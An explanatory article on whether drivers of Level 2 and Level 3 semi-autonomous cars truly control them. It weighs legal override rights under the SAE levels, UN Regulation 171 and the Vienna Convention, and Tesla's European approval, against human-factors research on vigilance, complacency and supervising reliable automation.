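# Driver override and real control in semi-autonomous vehicles

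## How control is divided between a driver and a car's software

A semi-autonomous vehicle is a car whose software can steer, brake and accelerate over long stretches while a person in the driver's seat still has some responsibility for the driving. In most of these cars the person must watch the road the whole time, but in a few they only have to take over when the car signals them to. Either way, they can normally override the software by turning the wheel, pressing a pedal or changing gear. Because of this, regulators and manufacturers tend to describe drivers as being in control of the car.

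Whether a driver is in control depends on what happens in the few seconds after the software makes a mistake. A driver who has been watching the road may correct the error before a passenger notices it, while one who has fallen asleep has the same wheel, pedals and right to use them but will correct nothing. People use the word "control" for both situations. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the numbered levels of automation, discourages using the word without qualification because its technical, legal and popular meanings differ so much.

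### The levels of automation

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, splits driving into parts and classifies systems by who does each part. The parts include steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to other vehicles, people and obstacles. They also include the fallback, which means dealing with the situation when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions (type of road, weather, speed) it was designed for.

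| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Software does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Software | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Software | Software | Person, when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | Software | Software | Software, within set conditions |
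| 5, full automation | Software | Software | Software, wherever a person could drive |

Automatic emergency braking has no row here, since it acts for a moment and then stops, and the levels cover only sustained driving.

The most important distinction for driver override is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the software moves the car and the driver supervises it continuously. The software may misread a lane marking without giving any warning, which engineers call a silent failure, and then only the driver can notice the error. At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road, and SAE International assumes that the car will request a takeover early enough for the person to respond properly. But a broken suspension part may never trigger a request, and SAE still expects the person to feel that something is wrong and take over unprompted.

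A car can allow hands-free driving and still be Level 2. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, also requires drivers to watch the road. Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) puts both systems at Level 2. When Tesla brought its system to the Netherlands in 2026, the Polish news site Interia reported in *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* that the driver must step in when danger arises, even if the car gives no warning, and is responsible for a crash. Manufacturers also sell "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" systems, but SAE's scheme rules out qualified levels because they blur who is supposed to do what.

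Level 3 has had a short and not very successful commercial history. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval for its Drive Pilot in December 2021, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes both German firms' retreat to high cost, weak demand and slow regulation. Mercedes left Drive Pilot off its refreshed S-Class in favour of a Level 2 system that works in more places. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series either, though it is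 still developing the technology.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Ford and General Motors plan eyes-off systems for 2028, and that Volkswagen is testing one in Hefei, China, with deliveries planned for 2027. For now, though, a driver who buys a car that steers itself is almost certainly buying a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise.

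SAE International states explicitly that a level of driving automation describes a role, whether or not anyone is performing it. Manufacturers assign the level based on what they designed the system to do, and no set of outside tests can establish it. A driver who neglects the road while using a Level 1 system is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still what the standard calls the "fallback-ready user". This approach is sensible because a car's level would otherwise change whenever someone glanced at a phone. However, it also means that a car's level is not enough to determine whether its driver could have prevented a particular crash.

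### Four things that people call control

To settle that, it helps to take the everyday word apart. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, trace how control relates to ability, authority and responsibility. In a car the four come to this:

- **Authority** is permission to decide: who may steer, and who may take the steering away from whom.
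- **Ability** is having what it takes to act well in time, including skill, attention, information and working equipment.
- **Actual control** belongs to whoever's input is moving the car at this moment.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to see that things go right, and afterwards the liability to blame if they do not.

In a driving lesson, control, authority, and responsibility can be divided between two people. The learner steers, so the learner has actual control. The instructor has the authority to take over, a second brake pedal to do it with, and much of the responsibility for what happens. An instructor who is reading a message still has the authority, the pedal, and the responsibility, but loses the ability to take over.

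Ability, authority, control and responsibility also depend on each other. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, draw on earlier work for three of the links: ability makes control possible, responsibility gives a person a reason to exercise control, and exercising control brings responsibility. One can add a rule of fairness: nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to change, or have authority over more than they are able to handle. Level 2 meets the first condition on paper, since the driver may intervene at any moment, but whether it meets the second depends on what the driver is doing at the time.

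Designers often say that the human must have final authority over the automation, but Inagaki and Sheridan, two engineers who study automation, argue that this depends on the context because human capabilities are limited.

Two more terms follow from these four. **Nominal control** is the control a person is said to have by law, contract or design. It consists of authority, the physical means to exercise it and, usually, the responsibility that comes with it. **Effective control** is the ability to intervene in time to change what the vehicle does, given what the person perceives, understands and can physically do.

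A driver can have either effective or actual control without the other. An attentive Level 2 driver with hands in their lap is not moving the car but could redirect it within a second or two, and so has only effective control. Someone steering by hand across black ice has only actual control, because theirs is the only input the car receives but it does not affect where the car goes.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's international rules for approving Level 2 systems, is a clear example of nominal control. Under these rules, only the driver is "in charge and responsible", the software assists, and nothing may limit the driver's ability to intervene. But the regulation also states that the better a system works, the more a driver will trust it and the less closely the driver may supervise it. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between Levels 2 and 3, where systems have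 this kind of problem.

### The stages of intervening

An override takes several steps, though it looks like the single act of putting a hand on the wheel. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it, and then the car has to respond. The override can fail at any of these steps.

*Noticing* fails when the driver looks away, and it can also fail while the driver is watching the road. UNECE requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver for physical signs of disengagement, issue warnings, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. It acknowledges that this monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

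*Understanding* fails when the driver sees the car move sideways and mistakes this for a lane change. A worse mistake is to misunderstand who is driving. If the steering assistance has switched off but the driver believes it is still on, nobody is steering. Lu and colleagues reasonably leave this case out of their list of driving states because neither the driver nor the software is performing the task.

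*Deciding* takes longer when the situation is unfamiliar. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, explain this with an older classification of human behaviour, which separates skills that run without conscious attention, actions that follow a learned rule, and reasoning through unfamiliar problems. For a newly licensed European driver, they count 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 reasoning behaviours. Software takes over many of the skills, and without practice these can decay until the driver has to think about actions that were once automatic. Heikoop and Hagenzieker therefore call it misplaced to expect a fallback driver to perform like someone who has been driving all along. Their argument rests on definitions and earlier literature, with some admitted guesswork about Level 3, and they did not measure drivers'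 response times. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would make drivers slowest in the rare situations that the software cannot handle.

*Acting* fails if the driver has reclined the seat, is holding a laptop, or turns the wheel too far in a panic. The driver can't control the last stage, the *car's response*, because tyres need grip and a heavy vehicle needs time to change direction.

None of these failures removes the driver's nominal control. A driver on black ice, or one who has misread the situation, still has the full right to override the software. Effective control requires every step in the chain to be completed before the harm occurs.

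### From the steering wheel to the road wheels

The car's response also depends on what connects the driver to the wheels. In a conventional car the connection is mechanical. The steering wheel turns a shaft, a gear at its end pushes a bar sideways, and the bar turns the front wheels. An electric motor usually helps the driver turn them. Lane-centring software can steer by commanding the same motor, so the driver and the software move the same parts, and a driver who pulls firmly enough overrides the software. If the electronics fail, the steering gets heavy but still works.

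Drive-by-wire replaces the mechanical connection with an electronic one. A sensor measures how far the driver has turned the wheel or pressed the pedal, a computer calculates a response, and motors carry it out. Accelerator pedals in modern cars already work this way, and some manufacturers have extended it to steering. The software receives the driver's input as a signal, which it can pass on unchanged, scale down at high speed, blend with a signal of its own or, in principle, ignore.

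A diagram by Lu and colleagues makes the difference easy to see. They give the driver and the automation each a switch (on or off) and a weight for each control task. For steering, the diagram amounts to a sum:

steering command = (driver's switch × driver's weight × driver's signal) + (software's switch × software's weight × software's signal)

In manual driving, only the driver's input steers the car, while at Level 2, in normal running, only the software's does. If both inputs are active, they share the steering in proportion to the weight each is given. An override either replaces the software's input with the driver's or shifts the weights toward the driver, and someone has to decide how hard the driver must pull on the wheel to trigger it. A steering shaft connects the driver to the road wheels through steel, which no program can disconnect. With steer-by-wire, a value in a computer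 determines whether the driver's input reaches the wheels. Engineers protect against faults with duplicate sensors, motors and power supplies, and an attentive driver in a well-made car may never feel the difference, but the override still depends on the software and electronics carrying it out correctly.

Designers may want the software to delay returning control to the driver. SAE International expects a Level 2 system to disengage immediately when the driver asks, but a Level 4 system may take longer. In a tight curve, for instance, it may hand over gradually until the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged.

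### A car drifting towards a barrier

Take a Level 2 car on a motorway at 108 kilometres per hour, or 30 metres per second. There are 1.5 metres between its side and the crash barrier. The software misreads a worn lane marking and lets the car drift sideways at half a metre per second, with no warning. The time available is the gap divided by the speed of the drift:

1.5 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 3 seconds

The car covers 90 metres in that time. The driver has effective control if all five stages fit into the three seconds. The stage times below are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

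| Stage | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Sleeping driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | Does not happen |
| Understand | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | – |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | – |
| Act | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | – |
| Car responds | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | – |
| Total | 1.8 s | 4.0 s | No intervention |

The attentive driver finishes responding with more than a second to spare. The sleeping driver never begins to respond. The distracted driver, who was reading a message, looks up after two seconds and understands the problem at 2.8 seconds. The car hits the barrier at 3.0 seconds, while this driver is still deciding what to do. The distracted driver is awake, understands the danger and has the right to turn the wheel, but has no effective control over the outcome.

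Whether a driver can correct the drift in time depends on how fast the car is drifting. At 0.3 metres per second, a driver has five seconds to act, and the distracted driver regains control with a second to spare. At one metre per second, a driver has only a second and a half, and even the attentive driver is too late. Effective control therefore depends on how the time a driver needs compares with the time the situation allows. It is not a fixed property of the driver or the car, so a driver can have it on one stretch of road and lose it on the next without doing anything differently.

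Lu and colleagues classify drivers by what they are doing, so they would put the three drivers in different states. One monitors permanently, one monitors some of the time, and one does not monitor at all. Under SAE's definitions, all three are drivers of a Level 2 car and have the same job. Under UNECE's rules, each of them remains responsible, including the one who is asleep.

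## The view that a driver who can override the system is in control

Many manufacturers and regulators would accept that the sleeping driver cannot steer away from the barrier, but would still describe that driver as being in control of the car. In their view, control belongs to the person who has the means to override the software and the duty to use them. When someone dozes off in a car with no automation and hits the barrier, people blame the driver for neglecting the steering and do not conclude that the driver never had control. On this view, a Level 2 system reduces the driver's work but does not change who is in control.

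CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, helped develop UN Regulation 171 and welcomed it for keeping the driver fully responsible for watching the road and the system. When RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's supervised system in 2026, it likewise told the public that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible and "must always remain in control".

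### The case for relying on the driver

A driver who sees a mattress lying in the lane can turn the wheel at once, without asking permission or working out why the software has not reacted. Under UN Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver can "at all times" override steering assistance by a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object. Overriding is useful in such cases because software tends to do worst in situations that its designers did not anticipate, and a person can apply general knowledge of the world to them.

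Supporters also argue that two agents catch more errors than one. Suppose the software mishandles one in every 1,000 difficult situations, and the driver catches 19 out of 20 of its mistakes. The pair then fails in

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

of those situations. If the same driver would mishandle one in 10,000 when driving alone, adding the software has halved the failures. These figures are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. With them, the pair does better than the driver alone only if the driver catches more than nine in ten of the software's mistakes. A driver who catches half of them leaves one failure in every 2,000 situations, five times as many as when driving unaided. The multiplication also assumes that the two fail independently. Low sun can blind a camera and a person at the same moment, and then the second agent adds little.

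The software can also catch the driver's mistakes. UNECE Regulation 171 requires automatic emergency braking in every car it covers, and the Level 2 system may not suppress it. But a manually driven car can have emergency braking too, so this is no reason to let software steer.

UNECE admits that traffic rules vary so much between countries that a system may not manage to obey all of them when it changes lanes or turns. It relies on the two-agent argument to cover this weakness, saying that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". The rules therefore assume that drivers compensate, and whether they do depends on how well they supervise.

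The last argument is that at Level 2 the duty to watch the road always stays with the driver. At Level 3 it passes back and forth between the car and the driver, so after a crash somebody has to establish which of them had it at the critical moment. UNECE states that the driver's responsibility for control of a Level 2 vehicle does not transfer, even during a manoeuvre that the software starts. A driver who knows this has no excuse for assuming that the car will deal with a hazard, and a manufacturer has no reason to tell the driver otherwise. Who pays damages after a crash is a separate legal question, and the answer can differ.

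### How an override works

Steering is the hardest input for the software to interpret, because drivers rest their hands on the wheel for long periods without meaning to steer. In a conventional car, a sensor on the steering column measures torque, the twisting force between the wheel and the mechanism below it. When the driver pulls against the motor, the column twists slightly and the sensor reading rises. The software yields to the driver if the reading exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it keeps steering, and it may treat the small torque as a sign that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

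Engineers have to choose the threshold with care. If they set it too low, a bump in the road or the weight of a resting arm can cancel the steering without the driver intending it or perhaps even noticing. If they set it too high, the driver has to wrestle the car in an emergency. In the original 2024 text of Regulation 171, UNECE caps the effort at 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that comes to

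50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 newton-metres

of torque. Most adults can manage this easily with one hand, provided the hand is free.

The pedals are simpler, but each of them displaces only part of the system. The table gives the minimum that the 2024 text requires.

| Driver's input | What it displaces | What may continue | How assistance comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than the system | Speed control | Steering assistance | Only after a separate action by the driver |
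| Accelerating harder than the system | Speed control, while the pedal is down | Steering assistance | By itself, up to the current maximum speed |
| Turning the wheel | Steering assistance | Speed control | The manufacturer decides |

A driver who presses the accelerator to get past a lorry has overridden half of the system. The software still steers but no longer controls the speed, so it no longer keeps the gap to the car in front. Speed control returns automatically when the driver releases the accelerator, but after braking, the driver has to switch it back on. This makes sense because a driver who brakes has usually seen a reason to slow down, and the car should not speed up again when the driver releases the brake.

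A manufacturer may go beyond these minimums and let one input cancel all the assistance. A tap on the brake could end the steering assistance in one approved car and leave it running in another. UNECE also allows the driver to make small steering corrections, such as a swerve around a pothole, after which the software resumes. A driver who changes cars may therefore be wrong about what the software is still doing after an override.

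To prevent this, UNECE requires the car to show whether the system is active or on stand-by, using messages that the driver can see, hear or feel. When the driver switches the system off, the car may not switch to another mode that keeps it moving or steering by itself. The manufacturer must also ensure that drivers can manage the moment when they accelerate past the highest speed at which the system may assist, for example by not withdrawing the steering assistance while their hands are off the wheel.

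Manufacturers must explain all this, including how to override the system, free of charge and in language an ordinary buyer can follow. But UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material.

### The Vienna Convention

The link between override and control also has a basis in treaty law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It was unclear whether a car that steers itself breaks this rule. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 settled the matter for driver assistance systems. A system satisfies the rule if it complies with the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

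For a system in that last group, the test requires only that an override be possible. The driver's attention and reaction time do not matter, although the driver still has a general duty to keep the vehicle under control. This is the purest legal form of the view, and the control it requires is nominal.

### What Regulation 171 adds

Regulation 171 requires more than a working override. It defines driver override as any action by which the driver "temporarily" intervenes in the assistance through the brakes, gears, accelerator or steering. The driver also has a separate right to switch the system off at any time. The regulation defines dynamic control as all the real-time tasks of moving the vehicle: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. The software performs some of these tasks, so when UNECE puts the driver in charge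 of all of them, it is assigning responsibility for the driving rather than describing whose input is moving the car.

The UNECE regulation goes beyond the Vienna Convention mainly by also requiring manufacturers to design the system so that the driver can cope with whatever it does, including when it fails, and to allow for the driver's reaction time. Manufacturers can do this by limiting how hard the software steers, adjusting the car's position in its lane or monitoring the driver. They have to describe their approach to the approval authority, which assesses it.

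This general requirement sets no figure for the reaction time, and the regulation's numerical limits would not be enough without it. In ordinary lane-keeping, the 2024 text normally limits a car's sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared. It also limits how quickly the software can build that acceleration up, to 5 metres per second cubed averaged over half a second. Suppose the software steers the wrong way on a straight road while staying inside both limits, with the barrier 1.5 metres away as before:

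- The acceleration takes 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum. By then the car has moved 0.18 metres and is travelling sideways at 0.9 metres per second.
- It covers the remaining 1.32 metres in about 0.7 seconds.

The car reaches the barrier after roughly 1.3 seconds, but the attentive driver in the earlier example needed 1.8. A manufacturer who takes the reaction-time requirement seriously has to keep the software well inside the limits when a barrier or another vehicle is close. How well this protects drivers depends on what reaction time the manufacturer assumes and whether the authority challenges that assumption.

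For driver monitoring, the 2024 text sets the latest moments at which a car travelling above 10 kilometres per hour must react to a driver who looks away and keeps looking away:

| Time since looking away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more forcefully, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over at once |
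| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres before the first compulsory warning and 540 metres before it must begin to stop. Manufacturers may have the system act sooner, but the required timings help a driver who has stopped supervising for a while more than one who glances at a phone at the wrong moment. In the earlier example, the drifting car hit the barrier after three seconds, two seconds before the first warning would have been due.

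UNECE defines a driver as disengaged when the system determines that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. The system will usually not classify a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else as disengaged. Because of this limit of monitoring, which UNECE acknowledges, the regulation has to assume that the driver is paying attention.

### The later amendments

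The first version of Regulation 171 left blank the parts on hands-free driving and on lane changes that the software starts by itself. A first package of amendments filled some of these gaps. It covers manoeuvres that the system initiates and lets some systems skip the request to put hands on the wheel, according to UNECE's *UN R171* (2024). The United Nations (2025) notified the countries applying the regulation that none had objected within six months and that the package had bound them since 26 September 2025.

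A second package followed quickly. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists it among the amendments that the responsible committee adopted that month, along with a separate new regulation for automated driving systems. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group that opposes the expansion, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that cars may overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on every type of road, including city streets.

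Some governments had doubts as well. According to the minutes in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January 2026 why the regulation changed so often and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked much the same. The chair of the drafting group replied that each package added new uses and did not repair safety defects in the previous one, but did not address the question about evidence. The chair of the parent working party then said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

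Norway also welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring in the second package, but warned that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the software could bring assistance too close to automated driving. This objection bears directly on the override view. A driver who has to confirm a lane change decides before the car moves, but when the software starts the change, the driver has to notice it, judge it and stop it if it is wrong. The driver has the same right to override either way, but a driver who does nothing when the software starts the manoeuvre has in effect approved it.

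UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to define a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour or more, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no crossings or junctions at road level. The working party submitted it, along with other changes, for a vote in November 2026.

### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's supervised system reached European roads through an exemption, because it does not fully comply with Regulation 171. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that RDW granted it provisional approval on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets member states approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate if it offers an equivalent level of safety. The approval initially covers only the country that grants it, but other states can recognise it individually. Twelve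 EU states had done so by early December, most recently Italy. Ford had used the same article for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise.

RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. The car warns drivers who are not attentive enough and temporarily locks them out of the system if they remain inattentive. RDW claims this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but its public explanation includes no crash figures to support this.

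According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, the Dutch reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven around 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging but weak evidence. The average is only about 600 kilometres per car, and much depends on which incidents counted as relevant. Fatal crashes are also too rare to show up over such a distance. Even at ten deaths per billion kilometres, a high rate for western Europe, the expected number of deaths in 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving is 0.24.

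American experience does not apply directly to Europe either. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and authorities check them afterwards, while European authorities approve cars in advance. RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. TechCentral.ie notes that in Europe an authority also tests each update and can refuse it before Tesla releases it.

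Other governments objected mainly to the product's name, to speeding and to driver inattention. In October 2026, after pressure from Germany's transport ministry, Tesla changed the system's European name from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving. Sweden's transport administration wanted Tesla to remove the "speed offset", a setting that lets the driver tell the car to exceed the posted limit. France also raised concerns about speed, and about whether drivers were paying attention.

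Tesla reduced the largest offset from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and Jakobi adds that the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. This may be a response to Regulation 171, whose original text forbids a default offset above the speed limit. Above 130 kilometres per hour the driver must now hold the wheel, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier than before.

Nobody seems to doubt that the driver can override the car, and none of these reported objections concerns that ability. The changes deal with how fast the car may go, how soon it warns the driver and where the driver's hands must be, all of which affect how much time the driver has and how quickly the driver can act. Even the regulators who say that the driver is always in control are in practice negotiating the conditions that make an override effective.

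EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. National experts met in June and October 2026 without voting. On 25 November, a European Commission spokesperson said the next meeting to consider the system had moved to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a "possible vote". The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but according to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, all the parties involved still think technical changes are needed to resolve safety concerns.

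The outcome was still undecided at the start of December. Germany had said it would support EU approval, although it had not recognised the Dutch approval, and France had said it would not authorise the system in its present form. If the member states reject the draft, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that depend on it will lapse after six months.

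## The view that a supervising driver is in control only in name

Critics of the override view accept that drivers have the right and the means to take over. But they argue that people are bad at supervising reliable software, and get worse at it as the software improves. A driver who has watched a car steer itself correctly for six months may struggle to correct it when it goes wrong. These critics therefore consider the driver's control only nominal.

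The argument predates cars that steer themselves. Bainbridge made it about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who distrust human operators automate the easy work and leave the operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

*The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), by Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Donald Norman, examines the problem in cars. Norman had long argued that the danger is greatest when cars are mostly automated but still need a person. A driver may have three seconds to work out what has gone wrong and no training with the system, whereas a plant operator or an airline pilot often has minutes and has trained for it.

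### The argument step by step

Applied to a Level 2 car, the argument runs like this:

1. The software can fail silently, so supervising it takes continuous attention.
2. Software that rarely fails gives this attention almost nothing to do, and it lapses.
3. Drivers who are not driving lose practice, and they lose track of the traffic around them.
4. The failures that remain therefore tend to come when the driver is least ready for them.

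The claim about lapses of attention comes from laboratory studies of vigilance. In the 1940s the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

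That limit depends on how faint the signal is. In a 100-minute listening experiment that Loeb and Binford published in 1963, people missed about 70 per cent of sounds that were 0.6 decibels louder than the background, but only about 1 per cent of those that were 2.1 decibels louder. A car that starts to drift within its lane is a fainter signal than a lorry stopped across the road, because the drift looks like ordinary driving until the car nears the edge. The vigilance studies therefore give the critics the most support on silent failures that begin gently.

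Forcing people to do something does not reliably make them pay attention. Plant managers used to have operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can touch the wheel when prompted without paying attention to the road.

Bainbridge compared experienced and inexperienced operators making the same adjustment. The experienced ones made few movements and the process settled quickly, while the inexperienced ones overshot the target, corrected and overshot again. An expert who has spent years watching a machine instead of operating it may have become a beginner again. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most training,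 since their operators get the least practice, whereas car buyers get only an owner's manual.

This part of the argument applies less well to cars, at least for now. Most people who use Level 2 systems learned to drive without them and still drive by hand on many trips. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of a similar generation, the former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

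Losing track of the situation is a more immediate problem. Bainbridge reported that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has to decide whether to swerve without knowing whether a motorcycle is in the next lane.

Automation can also hide the start of a failure by compensating for a growing fault until it no longer can. Lane-centring software might compensate for a tyre that is slowly losing air, and the driver would then take over a car that already handles badly. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

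She said a human monitor cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant uses the computer because it makes better decisions than people do. Drivers have an easier task because they can see that the car is heading for a barrier without following the software's calculations, although they may see it too late.

Psychologists also disagree about what happens to attention when the work gets lighter. *The Driver Has Control*, by Johns, Miller and colleagues, describes three possibilities. Attention may shrink to fit the lighter task, then fall short when demand suddenly rises. Drivers may instead rest and have more attention in reserve, or they may notice that the task has become harder and make up for it with extra effort. In a Stanford simulator, students who had been riding in an automated car avoided hazards about as well as students who had driven throughout. But the first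 group had a seven-second warning before the handover and at least five more seconds before a hazard appeared, so the experiment did not test silent failures. The hazards may also have been too easy to show a difference between the groups.

### Complacency, mode confusion and being out of the loop

Critics often fail to distinguish between the mental failures that can affect a supervising driver. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists them separately among automation's pitfalls, which include loss of situation and mode awareness, loss of skill, and misuse. The differences matter because a remedy for one may not help with another.

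*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes **complacency** as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will. Complacent drivers check the car less often, or see it drift and wait for it to correct itself. They learn to do this because nearly every time they failed to check, nothing happened. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds that companies make the risk worse when they market a car as capable of "autonomous driving" but rely on the driver to step in.

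**Mode confusion** is a mistaken belief about what the software is doing, such as thinking that it still controls the speed while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The driver may be alert and watching the road, so a camera that checks for attention won't detect the mistake. A clearer display would help more. *To automate or not to automate* calls such errors a classic problem and attributes problems of this kind to systems that still depend on a person for part of the job.

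Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) complained in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* that researchers had used the phrase **out of the loop** for years without agreeing on its meaning. They proposed definitions based on whether the driver is in physical control and how closely the driver monitors the situation. Someone who steers and watches the road is in the loop, a Level 2 driver who only watches is "on the loop", and one who does neither is out of it. Hands-free driving therefore does not put drivers out of the loop unless they also stop monitoring. Drivers who do stop need time to rebuild a picture of the road before they can act sensibly.

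### The European Transport Safety Council's case

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) used this argument against wider approval of hands-free systems. In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* (2026), it warned that drivers become passive supervisors as the software takes over more of the work. It was especially worried about manoeuvres that the software starts at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, where it said drivers have little or no chance to override unless they react very fast and already have a foot on the brake.

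ETSC also asked why regulators were expanding assistance when they were writing separate rules for cars in which the software, not the driver, is responsible for the driving. The two kinds of car may steer, overtake and change speed in almost the same way, but in a car with assistance the driver is responsible for everything. Drivers may not know which kind they are in. If they guess wrong, they take the blame for driving they could not control, a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

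After RDW approved Tesla's system in the Netherlands, ETSC sent it nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked, among other things, how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, whether the car can detect that a driver is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months of use. The question about prolonged use is central to the critics' argument. An owner in the sixth month of use may have stopped expecting the software to make mistakes, whereas a professional tester expects them and looks for them.

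ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* says that drivers supervise less as systems become more capable, and that driver monitoring can reduce this decline but not eliminate it. It refers to human-factors research only in general terms and does not quantify the decline. Without a number, nobody can tell whether a more capable system ends up safer or more dangerous.

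### When fewer failures mean more crashes

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, show how to combine the two effects. They were writing about test cars with a professional supervisor on board, but suggest that a similar approach could suit highly capable semi-autonomous cars on sale to the public. If every failure that the driver misses or mishandles ends in a crash, then:

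crashes from software failures = number of failures × share the driver fails to correct

As failures become rarer, the supervisor becomes less likely to correct each one, and Koopman and Osyk stress that this relationship is not linear. The table uses invented figures, and its second column assumes that a person drives 10,000 miles a year.

| Failures per million miles | How often one driver meets a failure | Share not corrected | Crashes per million miles |
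|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About twice a week | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | Once a year | 5% | 5 |
| 100 | Once a year | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | Once in 100 years | 100% | 1 |

With the first system, the driver has to correct something about twice a week, stays alert, and misses 0.1 per cent of failures. Engineers then make the software a hundred times more reliable. If drivers now miss 5 per cent of failures, crashes fall by half, even though drivers have become fifty times worse at correcting the car. If they miss 10 per cent, the number of crashes stays the same, and if they miss 20 per cent, it doubles.

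In the last row, the driver has no effective control and crashes are rarest, so a loss of effective control does not by itself prove that a car has become more dangerous. The danger is in the middle rows, where failures are too rare to keep the driver alert but common enough to cause many crashes.

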